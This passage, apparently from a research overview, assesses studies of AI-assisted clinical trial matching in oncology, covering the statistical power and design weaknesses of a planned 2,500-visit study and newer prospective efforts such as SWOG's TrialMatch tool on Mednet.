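The planned sample of 2,500 visits would give the study an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.57 percentage points in enrolment, which is a large effect for this kind of study. If the calculation resembles an ordinary comparison of two groups of 1,250, it implies that about 1.2% of patients enrol under usual care, and the study could reliably detect a rise to 2.8%. A gain of 0.7 points, as in the RECTIFIER trial, would have only about a 30% chance of reaching statistical significance. The actual analysis compares each doctor's AI months with the same doctor's usual months, so its power may differ somewhat.

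Comparing each doctor's enrolment with and without the AI removes the effect of differences between doctors who recruit often and those who rarely do. But a doctor who learns about a trial from a report in March may suggest it to other patients in April, which would raise enrolment under usual care and make the AI look less useful. Trials also open and close during the year, though frequent switching should spread these changes fairly evenly between AI and usual-care periods.

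The study was due to start in January 2026, with an interim analysis expected in June, after 1,250 visits. No results appear to have been published by early December.

Most other prospective work has not reported effects on enrolment. Giuliani Schmitt and colleagues write that the effect of their GPT-4o screening on enrolment at UT Southwestern is still to be determined. *Neuroymbolic AI Model Improves Efficiency and Inclusivity of Prescreening Process* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a prospective study in which AI-assisted prescreening made the group of patients considered eligible for a national prostate cancer trial more diverse, but the article gives no enrolment figures.

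A study that began in August 2026 may show whether trial suggestions help doctors outside large research centres. *TrialMatch* (2026), from the cancer research network SWOG, describes a tool on Mednet, an online community for oncologists, about two thirds of whom work at community sites. Doctors can describe a case in ordinary language and get a list of trials recruiting nearby. The tool also shows relevant trials, without a search, to doctors reading answers to clinical questions on the site. Over six months, SWOG will combine surveys from before and after doctors use the tool with data on enrolment in trials that the US National Cancer Institute supports. The announcement mentions no control group, and without one it would be hard to tell whether the tool caused any rise in enrolment.
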